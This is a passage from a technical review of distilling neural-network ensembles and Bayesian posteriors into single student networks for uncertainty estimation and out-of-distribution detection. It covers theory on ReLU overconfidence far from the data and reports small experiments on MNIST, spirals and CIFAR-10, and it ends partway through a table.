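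The other methods have regression versions that avoid this mix-up. Tran and colleagues give every head its own mean and variance. *Regression Prior Networks* replaces the Dirichlet with a Normal-Wishart distribution, which describes how the mean and precision (inverse variance) of a normal distribution vary between members. It trains the student by maximum likelihood and, as with the Dirichlet, anneals a temperature so that training starts from an ensemble reduced to its mean. Park and colleagues apply their factor model directly to the predicted values and fit a separate distribution to the members' noise variances.

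### Choosing the transfer set

The richer targets help only if the teacher's members disagree on some inputs in the transfer set. All members have fitted the same labels on the training inputs, and Malinin and colleagues note that an ensemble is typically less diverse there than on held-out data. Fathullah and Gales add that many modern image networks reach almost perfect training accuracy and are severely overconfident, which leaves little diversity to distil. A Dirichlet student trained only on such inputs gets mostly tightly clustered targets. On a toy problem with spiral-shaped classes, Malinin and colleagues found regions far from the data where the student's epistemic uncertainty was low although the teacher's was high.

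They responded by adding auxiliary inputs to the transfer set. In the toy problem these came from a thick ring around the training data. For CIFAR-10 they used the images of CIFAR-100, and for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet the images of CIFAR-10. The student learns to match the ensemble's predictions on these images, as it does on any others. The images don't need out-of-distribution labels, which earlier training methods for Dirichlet networks required because they aimed for tight distributions on familiar inputs and flat ones on inputs known to be unfamiliar. The distilled student instead copies the ensemble, so where the ensemble is confidently wrong about an auxiliary image, the student learns to be confidently wrong too.

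Data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, also affects what the student learns. Malinin and colleagues ran the ensemble on the original images, then trained the student to match those predictions on copies that they had randomly flipped, shifted by up to four pixels or rotated by up to 15 degrees. The student thus learns to assign a rotated image the same uncertainty as the original, even if the ensemble would have predicted something different for the rotated image.

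Held-out data from the training distribution are a compromise, and Park and colleagues recommend them. They show that, if the functions involved do not change too abruptly, the student's error on a new input is at most its error at the nearest transfer input plus a term proportional to the distance between the two. To keep that distance small on average, they advise choosing transfer inputs from regions where test inputs are common. This is sensible for accuracy but not for monitoring, because out-of-distribution inputs are by definition far from those regions, where the bound allows almost any error. Auxiliary data reduce the distance only for the kinds of unfamiliar input that the developers thought to include.

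### What each student stores, costs and discards

Each student uses less computation than its teacher but loses some of the information in the members' predictions. In the table, $K$ is the number of classes and $M$ is the number of members.

| Student | What it outputs or stores | Cost per prediction | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Dark Knowledge | $K$ class probabilities | One run | All disagreement among members |
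| Posterior expectation distillation | $K$ class probabilities and the expected entropy | One run | Which classes the members disagree about |
| Ensemble distribution distillation | $K$ Dirichlet parameters | One run | Any pattern of disagreement that a Dirichlet can't fit |
| Self-distribution distillation | $K$ Dirichlet parameters | One run | The same, and it never has independently trained members |
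| Credal ensemble distillation | $2K + 1$ numbers that define class intervals | One run and a search for the entropy bounds | How many members hold each view |
| Multi-head student (Hydra) | One body and $M$ heads | One run of the body and $M$ of the heads | Differences that the small heads can't express |
| Gaussian distillation | A mean, factor loadings and, for classes, a small matrix | One run and a cheap random draw per simulated member | Spread that does not follow a normal distribution |
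| Generator of predictions | One network that takes noise as an extra input | More than a single network, much less than the ensemble | Variety that the noise fails to reproduce |
| Generator of weights | One network that produces weights | A full run for every generated network | Only what the generator fails to imitate |

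## Theory: what averaging and distillation guarantee on unfamiliar inputs

A student can at best reproduce its teacher, so any guarantee must first hold for the teacher. Much of the theory concerns inputs very far from the training data, because ordinary networks behave simply there.

### Confidence far from the data

Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network made of such units and linear layers is piecewise affine, meaning that it divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this to prove that ReLU classifiers become arbitrarily confident far from their training data.

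The proof follows an input $x$ outwards along the ray $tx$ as the number $t$ grows. The regions are convex and finite in number, so the ray eventually enters one region and stays in it. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate:

$$z_k(tx) = t\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

Here $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed for the region. The logit of the class with the largest rate $v_k \cdot x$ exceeds the others by a steadily growing margin, so that class's softmax probability tends to 1. The theorem holds for almost every $x$, provided that no two classes share the same $v_k$ in a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider very weak.

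Suppose the two logits along a ray are $(2t, t)$. The gap between them is $t$, so the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-t})$, which tends to 1 as $t$ grows. Dividing the logits by a temperature, a common correction for overconfidence, only slows the growth. At a temperature of 5, the confidence reaches 95% at about $t = 15$ instead of $t = 3$ and keeps rising.

A radial basis function (RBF) network doesn't do this. It computes each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centred on the training points, and the bumps fade with distance. Hein and colleagues prove that its probabilities become nearly uniform far from the training points, and they give a distance beyond which this holds. For example, suppose there are two classes, the bumps have the form $e^{-r^2}$ at distance $r$, and the absolute differences between the two classes' weights add up to 10. Then every input more than 2.5 units from all training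 points gets probabilities within 0.01 of one half. Hein and colleagues describe finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values lie between 0 and 1 and an image can't move along a ray forever. For a photograph of an unknown object, the theorem is a warning about this type of function and doesn't predict the network's confidence.

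### Averaging over the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, show that averaging can stop the confidence from reaching 1, even if it covers only the last layer. They consider two classes and a single logit $w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features that the earlier layers compute. The earlier layers keep their trained weights. The last-layer weights $w$ get a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, so the logit is also Gaussian, with mean $\mu \cdot \phi$ and variance $\phi^\top \Sigma \phi$. The average of the sigmoid over that Gaussian has no closed form, but a standard method, the probit approximation, gives a probability of $\sigma(z)$ with

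$$z(x) = \frac{\mu \cdot \phi}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi}}$$

Far out along a ray, the features grow in proportion to $t$. The numerator then grows in proportion to $t$, and so does the square root in the denominator, so their ratio settles at a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the confidence in the limit is at most

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}\right)$$

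where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the smallest variance that the weights have in any direction.

The logits $(2t, t)$ can serve as a test case. Let a single feature equal $t$, and let its weight have mean 1 and variance $s^2$. The point estimate uses the weight 1 and has the gap $t$ as before. Averaging gives $z = t/\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2 t^2/8}$:

| $t$ | Point estimate | Averaged, $s^2 = 1$ | Averaged, $s^2 = 0.01$ |
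|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 70.0% | 73.1% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 80.4% | 95.0% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 82.9% | 99.98% |
| Limit | 100% | 83.1% | 99.99999% |

With one weight, $\lVert\mu\rVert = 1$ and $\lambda_{\min} = s^2$, so the bound for $s^2 = 1$ is $\sigma(1.596) = 83.1\%$, the same as the limit in the table. The exact limit is slightly higher. For inputs far from zero, almost every sampled weight gives a near-certain prediction for one class or the other, depending on its sign, and a normal variable with mean 1 and variance 1 is positive 84.1% of the time.

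As the last column shows, the theorem keeps the limit below 1, but how far below depends on the variance of the weights, so the guarantee is weak when the variance is small. Kristiadi and colleagues get their variance from a Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian to the posterior around the trained weights. They then tune the variance of the prior so that the network is confident on held-out familiar images and uncertain on images of random noise. This tuning also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the average confidence on real test images fell from 96.3% to 76.4%, although the predicted class never changes under the approximation.

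The theorem does not cover their experiments with more than two classes. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested on noise images scaled up by a factor of 2,000, last-layer averaging raised the AUROC from 10.9% to 100%. These are not valid images, and they are similar to the noise used for tuning. On real photographs, the AUROC rose only slightly, from 95.8% to 96.4% for house numbers and from 91.9% to 92.7% for scenes. The method failed for handwritten digits against scaled noise, with an average confidence of 99.9% and an AUROC of 9.6%, whereas a Gaussian over all layers reached 97.3%. But last-layer averaging adds little computation. Predicting the CIFAR-10 test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the point estimate and at least 100 for the versions that covered all layers, so it is an alternative to distillation for avoiding the need to run many networks.

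The bound does not cover deep ensembles, the most common teachers, because they have no Gaussian over their weights. By the theorem of Hein and colleagues, each member's confidence tends to 100% along almost every ray. With two classes and five members, the averaged confidence therefore tends to 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on how many members predict the same class, and nothing rules out 100%.

### The prior decides where the networks disagree

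The variance of the weights depends on the prior as well as the data, which is the basis of a more general objection. In *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021) argue that Bayes' rule alone does not link uncertainty to unfamiliar inputs. They imagine a model with only two possible functions, $g$ and $h$, that differ everywhere. If $g$ generated the data, a modest number of observations is enough to rule out $h$. Epistemic uncertainty then vanishes everywhere, including in regions with no observations. Real networks can represent many functions, but that alone doesn't show that the functions that fit the data will disagree on unfamiliar inputs.

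To rule out errors from approximate inference, Henning and colleagues study infinitely wide networks. These are equivalent to Gaussian processes, for which exact Bayesian inference is possible in regression. A Gaussian process has a kernel $k(x, x')$, the prior covariance between the function's values at two inputs. The kernel depends on the architecture and on the prior over weights. After one observation at $x_1$ with noise variance $\tau^2$, the uncertainty about the function's value at a new input $x_*$ is

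$$k(x_*, x_*) - \frac{k(x_*, x_1)^2}{k(x_1, x_1) + \tau^2}$$

With the RBF kernel $e^{-(x - x')^2/2}$, the prior variance is the same everywhere and the subtracted term shrinks with distance from the data, so uncertainty is high except near observations. Henning and colleagues compare the subtracted term to a standard estimate of the data's density. With a ReLU kernel, the prior variance instead depends on the input, and they found no way to relate the covariance to a distance.

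The simplest ReLU network shows what can go wrong. For one input, one hidden layer and no bias terms, the kernel formula reduces (up to a constant) to $xx'$ if both inputs have the same sign and to 0 otherwise. Suppose the only observation is at $x = 1$ and the noise variance is 0.01:

| Input | Variance with the RBF kernel | Variance with the ReLU kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (observed) | 0.010 | 0.010 |
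| 0.1 | 0.560 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.089 |
| −1 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Under this prior, every function is a straight line from the origin on each side of zero. A single observation at 1 therefore constrains the whole line on the positive side, and the model's variance at 0.1, where it has no data, is a hundred times smaller than at the observed input. The inference is exact, so this result comes from the prior rather than from an approximation.

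Bias terms and more layers make the functions less rigid, but Henning and colleagues still found that, on two-dimensional data from a mixture of two Gaussians, the uncertainty of a two-layer ReLU network was less suited to OOD detection than that of the RBF kernel. They saw similar behavior in finite-width networks when they sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which is slow but accurate. These are low-dimensional regression problems, and it is unclear how much carries over to large image classifiers.

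D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, add that one could choose a prior with the desired behaviour, but current methods can impose it only on a specified part of the input space, and no one knows in advance where OOD inputs will lie. They also expect OOD detection to conflict with accuracy. Developers usually build prior knowledge into a network across the whole input space, for example by making it insensitive to small shifts of an image. This helps the plausible functions agree on new inputs, which improves generalisation but removes the disagreement that a monitor needs.

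### Random weights and shifted inputs

Disagreement can also come with lower accuracy. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) report that a network averaged over HMC samples beat a point estimate by more than 5 percentage points on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, its accuracy was 44%, compared with 69% for the point estimate.

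Their explanation uses handwritten digits, whose border pixels are black in every training image. A black pixel has the value zero, so in a fully connected network the first-layer weights attached to it have no effect on any training prediction. The data provide no information about these weights, so their posterior is the same as their prior. Bayesian averaging therefore samples them at random from the prior. If noise brightens the border at test time, each sampled network multiplies the noise by its own random weights and passes the result to the next layer. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes the border weights towards zero, so a point estimate ignores the border.

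The same thing happens whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear equation. Suppose two pixels always add up to 1. Then adding any number $r$ to both weights and subtracting $r$ from the bias leaves every training prediction unchanged, because the contributions $r \cdot 1$ and $-r$ cancel. If the pixels add up to 1.5 in a corrupted image, the contributions no longer cancel, and a random amount $0.5r$ reaches the next layer. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the posterior equals the prior along any such direction in a fully connected first layer with a Gaussian prior. For convolutional networks, which apply the same weights to every small patch of an image, the equation must hold within the patches.

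They tested the explanation by adding noise to digit images along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least. This hurt the Bayesian average but hardly affected the point estimate. When they added noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation instead, the two did about equally well. The results across corruptions also fit the explanation. Noise tends to break linear relations between pixels and hurt the Bayesian average most, while rotating or shifting a digit mostly preserves them and did little relative damage. With one of the priors they tested, the Bayesian average was no more accurate than random guessing on brightened or foggy digits, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90%.

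Deep ensembles avoid this failure because ordinary training leaves each member's irrelevant weights near zero. Teachers with nearly the same distillation loss can therefore behave very differently on shifted inputs. A student that copies an accurate posterior's predictions on corrupted images will also copy its mistakes.

Izmailov and colleagues measured accuracy and did not test OOD detection, where the same mechanism could help. Random weights make the sampled networks disagree when an input breaks a relation that held throughout training, and a monitor should flag such inputs. If every member of an ensemble ignored the image border, the ensemble would give no signal when a faulty camera lit it up. This inference from their analysis suggests that a teacher's accuracy under shift is a poor guide to its value as a detector. They also propose a prior that gives little variance to weights along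 directions in which the training inputs barely vary. This prior improved accuracy on most corruptions, but it should also reduce disagreement about inputs that depart from the training data along those directions.

### More data and less disagreement

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) reject the whole approach of detecting OOD inputs with a classifier trained only on familiar classes. Such a classifier learns whatever features separate its classes. If it distinguishes cars from trucks by features that dogs share with trucks, it will classify a dog as a truck with high confidence. Its uncertainty is about which label is correct, but the monitor has to detect whether any of the labels applies.

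A classifier's uncertainty about the label doesn't reliably indicate whether an image is unfamiliar. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a good classifier is rightly unsure which label to give, although the images come from the training distribution. Standard scores based on the logits separated these images from OOD ones with an AUROC of only about 60%. The scores also did no better than chance at detecting images of striped textures, because classifiers were as confident on them as on familiar images. Across 14 pretrained models and three OOD data sets, a softmax confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar images also accepted 66.5% of the OOD images on average.

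Li and colleagues argue that averaging over networks doesn't solve this problem, even though it separates ambiguity from ignorance. Epistemic uncertainty is still uncertainty about labels, or more precisely about which parameters give the right labels. As the training set grows, the posterior concentrates on fewer parameter settings. With infinite data, epistemic uncertainty would disappear but there would still be photographs of unknown objects, so it can't be measuring whether an input is OOD.

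They took a ResNet-18 image network pretrained on ImageNet, froze its features, and trained a new last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They applied the Laplace approximation to that layer and scored inputs by the largest averaged probability. As they added training data, the posterior contracted and OOD detection got worse, approaching the performance of a point estimate.

The bound for last-layer averaging leads to the same conclusion. If a weight's variance is inversely proportional to the number of examples, 100 times as much data reduces a variance of 1 to 0.01. In the example with the logits $(2t, t)$, the limiting confidence then rises from 83.1% to 99.99999%, and the sampled networks barely disagree.

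The best defence is that the posterior contracts only where the data constrain it. Wang and Aitchison (2021), in *Bayesian OOD detection with aleatoric uncertainty and outlier exposure*, note that finite data leave the classifier's outputs undetermined in some regions of the input space, so more epistemic uncertainty should remain far from the data. The analysis of border pixels shows that a weight keeps its prior variance if no training input activates it, regardless of the number of examples. Suppose the last layer in the example has a second feature that is zero on all training inputs, with a weight of mean 0 and variance 1. An input with $t = 3$ and a value of 10 on the second feature gets an averaged confidence of 62%, compared with 95% without that feature, even though the variance of the first weight is only 0.01.

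This defence limits the argument of Li and colleagues but does not refute it. Their experiment modelled uncertainty in only a single layer, with frozen features and three classes, a setting in which data can determine the weights unusually well. It also scored inputs by total uncertainty, although mutual information would have matched the argument better. A full network has many more weight directions that the data do not constrain. But the defence works only for unfamiliar inputs that activate something the training data did not. When Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and a detector based on distance between features reached an AUROC of 53.7%. If every plausible network represents dogs as cats, the networks agree, and averaging them does not help.

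Wang and Aitchison also argue that aleatoric uncertainty can help detect out-of-distribution inputs, contrary to the common view. Image data sets are typically built by asking several people to label each picture and dropping the pictures on which they disagree. Someone who has to label a radio as a cat or a dog can only pick at random, so a (0.5, 0.5) prediction is a reasonable sign that no label applies. If $S$ annotators each choose class $k$ with probability $p_k$, the chance that they disagree is $1 - \sum_k p_k^S$. For ten annotators, that is 99.8% at (0.5, 0.5) and 9.6% at (0.99, 0.01). Wang and Aitchison trained a Bayesian classifier on CIFAR-10, using this formula as the likelihood for a set of outlier images. On photographs of house numbers, it reached an AUROC of 97.3%, compared with 90.4% for a Bayesian network that saw no outliers and 93.3% for a non-Bayesian network trained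 to be uncertain on outliers.

These results do not show that epistemic uncertainty is enough on its own, since the Bayesian network trained without outlier images performed much worse. They also do not show that total uncertainty works as a general score, because an operator's data stream, unlike the training set, has not been filtered to remove ambiguous pictures. Li and colleagues found that training on outliers improved the detection of most kinds of new class but lowered accuracy on familiar classes with a changed appearance by more than 10%.

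### The student outside its transfer set

Even with a perfect teacher, distillation constrains the student only at the transfer inputs. The loss is an average over those inputs, so two students that agree on all of them have the same loss, however much they differ elsewhere. D'Angelo and Henning similarly observe that the ordinary training loss averages over the training distribution, so it does not control uncertainty on other inputs unless developers explicitly train on them.

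One extra unit can greatly change the student's predictions on unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the input is a single number and all transfer inputs lie between −1 and 1. We add a ReLU unit to the student that computes $\max(0, x - 1)$, and add five times its output to the first of two logits. The unit outputs zero on every transfer input, so the loss is unchanged. At $x = 3$ it adds 10 to the first logit. If the student previously agreed with the teacher on (0.5, 0.5) there, it now gives the first class a probability of 99.995%. The distillation loss can't correct this, because its gradient for the unit's weights is zero at every transfer input. A penalty on large weights would shrink the unit's weights over time, just as it shrinks the weights of border pixels, but it would do so whatever the teacher predicts at $x = 3$.

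Away from the transfer set, a real student's outputs depend on its architecture, initial weights, penalty and training path. These act somewhat like a prior, but they are not chosen to reproduce the teacher's uncertainty. The student may still extrapolate well, since networks often generalise beyond their training points, but this has to be tested.

Auxiliary inputs extend the region that the loss covers, but the same problem remains outside it. Li and colleagues tested a related method by training a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, plus a third class for OOD inputs with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier recognised bottles and cans as OOD but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. A distilled student has no OOD class, but it faces the same difficulty with inputs unlike its auxiliary images.

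The student is also a point estimate, so if it is a ReLU network with a softmax output, the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to it. The averaged teacher with $s^2 = 1$ levels off at 83.1% confidence, a log-odds of 1.596. A ReLU student has to approximate that curve with straight segments, and the last segment extends forever. If its slope is 0.01 per unit where the teacher's is zero, the student reaches 99% confidence about 300 units further out. Such distances are irrelevant for images with bounded pixels, but a student with a steeper last segment would reach 99% confidence at a much shorter distance.

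### A Dirichlet student along a ray

Distribution distillation is meant to keep the teacher's disagreement, so one might hope that a Dirichlet student avoids this problem. Hein and colleagues consider only softmax probabilities, but the derivation below combines their lemma about rays with the Dirichlet formulas. It is not a theorem from the distillation literature.

If the student is a ReLU network, each of its logits $z_c$ eventually becomes a straight line in $t$. Its Dirichlet parameters are the exponentials $e^{z_c}$, so if the largest logit grows, their sum $\alpha_0$ grows at least as fast as the exponential of that logit. For large arguments, the digamma function satisfies $\psi(\alpha + 1) \approx \ln\alpha + 1/(2\alpha)$. Inserting this into the formula for the expected entropy and subtracting the result from the total entropy leaves

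$$I \approx \frac{K - 1}{2\alpha_0}$$

when all the parameters are large. For Dir(50, 50), this gives 0.005, which matches the exact value. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore inversely proportional to a concentration that grows exponentially. With the logits $(2t, t)$:

| $t$ | $\alpha_0$ | Average | Total | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.193 |
| 1 | 10.1 | (0.731, 0.269) | 0.582 | 0.046 |
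| 2 | 62.0 | (0.881, 0.119) | 0.365 | 0.0079 |
| 3 | 424 | (0.953, 0.047) | 0.191 | 0.0012 |

A monitor that uses the epistemic column would rate the input at $t = 3$ as more familiar than a smudged digit on which the student outputs Dir(50, 50). The teacher does the opposite. If its members have logit gaps $wt$, where $w$ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, they all output (0.5, 0.5) at $t = 0$, so their epistemic uncertainty is zero. Far from $t = 0$, each member is nearly certain, but 84.1% of them predict one class and 15.9% the other. The aleatoric part therefore tends to 0 and the epistemic part to 0.437.

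Mutual information falls even if the largest logit doesn't grow, because it can never exceed the total uncertainty, which goes to zero along almost every ray as the softmax average becomes certain. The concentration $\alpha_0$ goes to zero if all the logits fall, and only then. In that case, a monitor that used $\alpha_0$ as its score would raise an alarm, but one that used mutual information would not. If the slopes of ten logits were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all ten would be negative on one ray in 1,024. The slopes in trained networks aren't independent, so this figure is only a rough guide.

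The derivation applies only to the far end of a ray, so it does not establish how far out the decline begins. Transfer inputs at moderate distances can make the student's Dirichlet wide there, and the last linear region determines its behavior only beyond them. Malinin and colleagues saw holes of low uncertainty away from the spirals, which may have the same cause or may come from the lack of any constraint between the data and the far region.

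### Students with other outputs

The same derivation applies to the other designs. A student trained to output an expected entropy $h$ alongside its class probabilities $q$ does no better than the Dirichlet student. Along almost every ray, $H[q]$ goes to zero, so for any non-negative $h$ the difference $H[q] - h$ is at or below zero in the limit.

Students with several heads can do better. Like the members of a deep ensemble, the heads of a Hydra student each become certain but may predict different classes, in which case their mutual information stays well above zero. They may also all predict the same class.

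The factor model of Park and colleagues, with its mean $\mu(x)$ and loadings $\Phi(x)$, comes closest to last-layer averaging. If a ReLU network computes $\mu$ and $\Phi$ for a two-class problem with a single logit, the mean and standard deviation of that logit both grow linearly along a ray. Unless the loadings stop growing, the ratio of the two settles at a constant and the averaged confidence stays below 1. In a credal student, the predicted class becomes certain, but the interval widths come from a separate sigmoid and tend to 0 or 1 depending on the slope of the sigmoid's input. The set of predictions can therefore become very wide or shrink to a point. In both designs, the distillation loss does not constrain the slopes that determine these outcomes, because they belong to a region that contains no transfer inputs.

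## Small experiments that compare the student with a large teacher

The distillation loss does not constrain the student where there are no transfer inputs, so researchers have to test how a given student behaves there. With small networks, they can do this directly by building a teacher from 100 to about 100,000 networks and comparing its results with the student's. The difference is the error that distillation introduces.

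Most of these experiments use the negative log-likelihood, which is $-\ln$ of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, averaged over the test inputs. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always spreads its probability evenly over ten classes scores 2.303.

### A student trained on the whole plane

The first test of Bayesian Dark Knowledge had 20 training points in two classes on a plane. Korattikara and colleagues used networks with one hidden layer of ten units, small enough to run 20,000 samples of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo as a reference. They then measured the KL divergence between each model's predictions and the reference on a grid of points:

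| Model | Parameters | Divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | 40 | 0.246 |
| Teacher, about 1,000 SGLD samples | 40,000 | 0.007 |
| Student with one hidden layer of 10 units | 40 | 0.031 |
| Student with one hidden layer of 100 units | 400 | 0.014 |
| Student with two hidden layers of 10 units | 140 | 0.009 |

The point estimate gave one class or the other a probability near 1 even in two corners of the plane that held no data. A student of the same size had 87% less divergence, and the student with two layers came close to the teacher. The two-layer student also beat the wide student, though it had only about a third as many parameters, so the student's shape mattered as well as its size.

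This test covers places far from the training data but not places far from the transfer set, because the transfer inputs came from the same square as the grid. The result supports the claim that a small network can represent the teacher's uncertainty over a whole region if it is trained on the teacher's answers throughout that region.

For handwritten digits (the MNIST data set of 28-by-28-pixel images), the transfer inputs were training images with a little noise added, and the teacher was an average of about 10,000 networks. The teacher misclassified 1.271% of the test images, the student 1.307% and a point estimate 1.536%. The student made about four more errors per 10,000 images than the teacher and kept 86% of the teacher's advantage in accuracy over the point estimate. In negative log-likelihood, the teacher scored 0.0419, the student 0.0502 and the point estimate 0.0613, so the student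 kept only 57% of the advantage. Distillation therefore preserved the teacher's accuracy better than the quality of its probabilities, which a monitor depends on.

Korattikara and colleagues showed the digit student only images of digits. They left for future work whether their method reduces confident mistakes on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network. They also tested regression on 506 records of Boston house prices, where the student's average log-likelihood was −2.350, compared with −2.306 for the teacher and −2.764 for a point estimate. The gap between teacher and student is smaller than the standard error of either figure over 20 random splits.

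### Three spirals

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 networks from different random starts on three spiral arms, one per class, with 1,000 points in each. The arms get noisier and further apart towards the outside, so the plane contains both regions where classes overlap and large empty areas. Single networks misclassified 13.21% of the test points on average, and the ensemble misclassified 12.37%. The error rate was 12.39% for the student trained on the ensemble's average and 12.47% for the Dirichlet student. The Dirichlet student therefore misclassified three more of the 3,000 test points than the ensemble did.

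Malinin and colleagues also mapped each kind of uncertainty over the plane. Around the spirals, the student's maps resembled the teacher's and separated uncertainty due to class overlap from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. Further out, the student's map of epistemic uncertainty had holes where its value was low. The student had copied the teacher's classifications almost perfectly, and these holes could not be detected from its error rate on familiar points.

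With the ring of auxiliary inputs in the transfer set, the student's uncertainty far from the spirals followed the ensemble's much more closely, and its error hardly changed, at 12.50%. The ring supplied the teacher's answers in the region where the student had failed. As in the experiment with the whole square, the student was reliable in the regions that the transfer set covered. Such a ring can surround data on a plane but not a set of photographs.

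### Making the digits harder to copy

MNIST is a very easy test for distillation because the teacher is almost certain about nearly every digit. A student that is almost certain too will score well without having learned much about the teacher's uncertainty. For this reason, Vadera and Marlin (2019) argued in *Assessing the Robustness of Bayesian Dark Knowledge to Posterior Uncertainty* that MNIST is a poor benchmark, and they modified it in two ways.

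The first modification reduced the teacher's labelled data to 10,000, 20,000 or 30,000 images out of 60,000. The student still trained on all 60,000 images, without labels, so its errors can't be due to a shortage of transfer inputs. The second modification blacked out a randomly placed square in every training and test image, covering up to 86% of the image.

Vadera and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2020 with convolutional networks and added the expected entropy as a second target. With all 60,000 labels and a student of the same architecture as one teacher network, they found:

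| Share of image masked | Teacher's negative log-likelihood | Student's | Gap | Student's average error in expected entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.022 | 0.053 | 0.031 | 0.016 |
| 3% | 0.035 | 0.088 | 0.053 | 0.025 |
| 13% | 0.090 | 0.219 | 0.129 | 0.049 |
| 29% | 0.267 | 0.463 | 0.196 | 0.108 |
| 51% | 1.024 | 1.184 | 0.160 | 0.118 |
| 80% | 2.297 | 2.297 | 0.000 | 0.020 |

The gap is largest at moderate masking because both extremes are easy to imitate. The teacher gives nearly all its probability to one digit when there is no mask, and spreads it roughly evenly over the digits for every image when 80% of the image is hidden. The score there, 2.297, is almost exactly that of a uniform guess. At moderate masking, the teacher's distribution depends on what the square hides. One image might be a 3 or an 8, and another might be a 4, a 7 or a 9 with unequal probabilities, so the student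 has to learn a different distribution for each image.

With fewer labels, the teacher was even harder to copy. At 29% masking, the gap grew from 0.196 with 60,000 labels to 0.508 with 10,000. Even without masks, a teacher with 10,000 labels scored 0.048 and its student scored 0.214. This is a problem for distillation because averaging over many networks should help most when labels are scarce.

For CIFAR-10 photographs, as the number of labels rose from 10,000 to 50,000, the gap in negative log-likelihood fell from 0.460 to 0.253, but the error in expected entropy rose from 0.144 to 0.245. A developer who checked only the class probabilities would conclude that more labels had made the student a better copy, and would miss that its expected entropy, which it needs for epistemic uncertainty, had become less accurate.

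### Noisy targets and student size

Part of the loss came from training the student on the latest sampled network instead of a running average over the teacher. For a fully connected network on digits with 29% masking, the teacher scored 0.360, while its student scored 0.471 with the latest sample and 0.398 with the running average. Averaging the targets therefore removed about two thirds of the gap. For the convolutional network, averaging made almost no difference (0.472 and 0.463).

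The convolutional student was too small. Vadera and Marlin found that tripling its filters and hidden units cut its gap to the teacher by about 60%, and that using five times as many units did the same for the fully connected network. Vadera and colleagues then searched more systematically at 29% masking. Their baseline student, with the teacher's architecture and about 30,000 parameters, had a negative log-likelihood of 0.469. The best student they found scored 0.30, close to the teacher's 0.267, with about 6.6 times as many parameters and 6.4 times the computation. It came from pruning a larger network, which gave better students for the same resources than trying different widths.

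A student that uses 6.4 times the compute of one teacher network still needs far less than running 100,000 of them. But the original recipe of matching the student's architecture to the teacher's is unreliable, and the best size depended on the task. The best student had 9.9 times the baseline's parameters for the fully connected network and 4.7 times for CIFAR-10 with 20,000 labels.

### Detecting letters and photographs

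The out-of-distribution tests used the same harder data, with 29% masking for the digits and 20,000 labels for CIFAR-10. Vadera and colleagues compared their expected-entropy student with a Dirichlet student that learned from the same kind of SGLD stream. Malinin and colleagues had recommended lowering the temperature during training, but Vadera and colleagues held it at 2.5 because that gave a better likelihood.

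They tested the digit models on Japanese characters (KMNIST) and on letters in many typefaces (notMNIST). For the largest students, trained on the class probabilities of the latest sample, the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty was:

| Network and training data | OOD data | Teacher | Expected-entropy student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | KMNIST | 97.6% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
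| Fully connected, MNIST | notMNIST | 99.0% | 76.2% | 68.1% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | KMNIST | 95.6% | 93.2% | 95.2% |
| Convolutional, MNIST | notMNIST | 94.6% | 93.4% | 93.9% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 79.6% | 80.8% | 79.2% |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 75.2% | 76.7% | 71.3% |

The 97.6% in the first row appears as 94.8% in the paper's three other tables, which should describe the same teacher, so at least one figure is probably wrong. The tables also list the last data set as LSUN, a collection of scene photographs, while the text lists photographs of house numbers instead.

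On notMNIST, the fully connected teacher was the best detector in the table, and its students matched their teacher least closely. Vadera and colleagues do not explain this, but the analysis of border pixels by Izmailov and colleagues suggests a reason. A large letter can extend into the border pixels, where the weights of the teacher's networks are random, so the networks disagree strongly. The transfer set contains only digits, so the student is not trained to reproduce that disagreement. A convolutional network has no separate border weights to produce the effect. Nobody has tested this explanation on these models.

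The results for the fully connected network also varied a great deal with the training choices. These are the four versions of each student on notMNIST, with the negative log-likelihood on digits beside the AUROC of epistemic uncertainty:

| Student size | Target for training | Expected-entropy student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|
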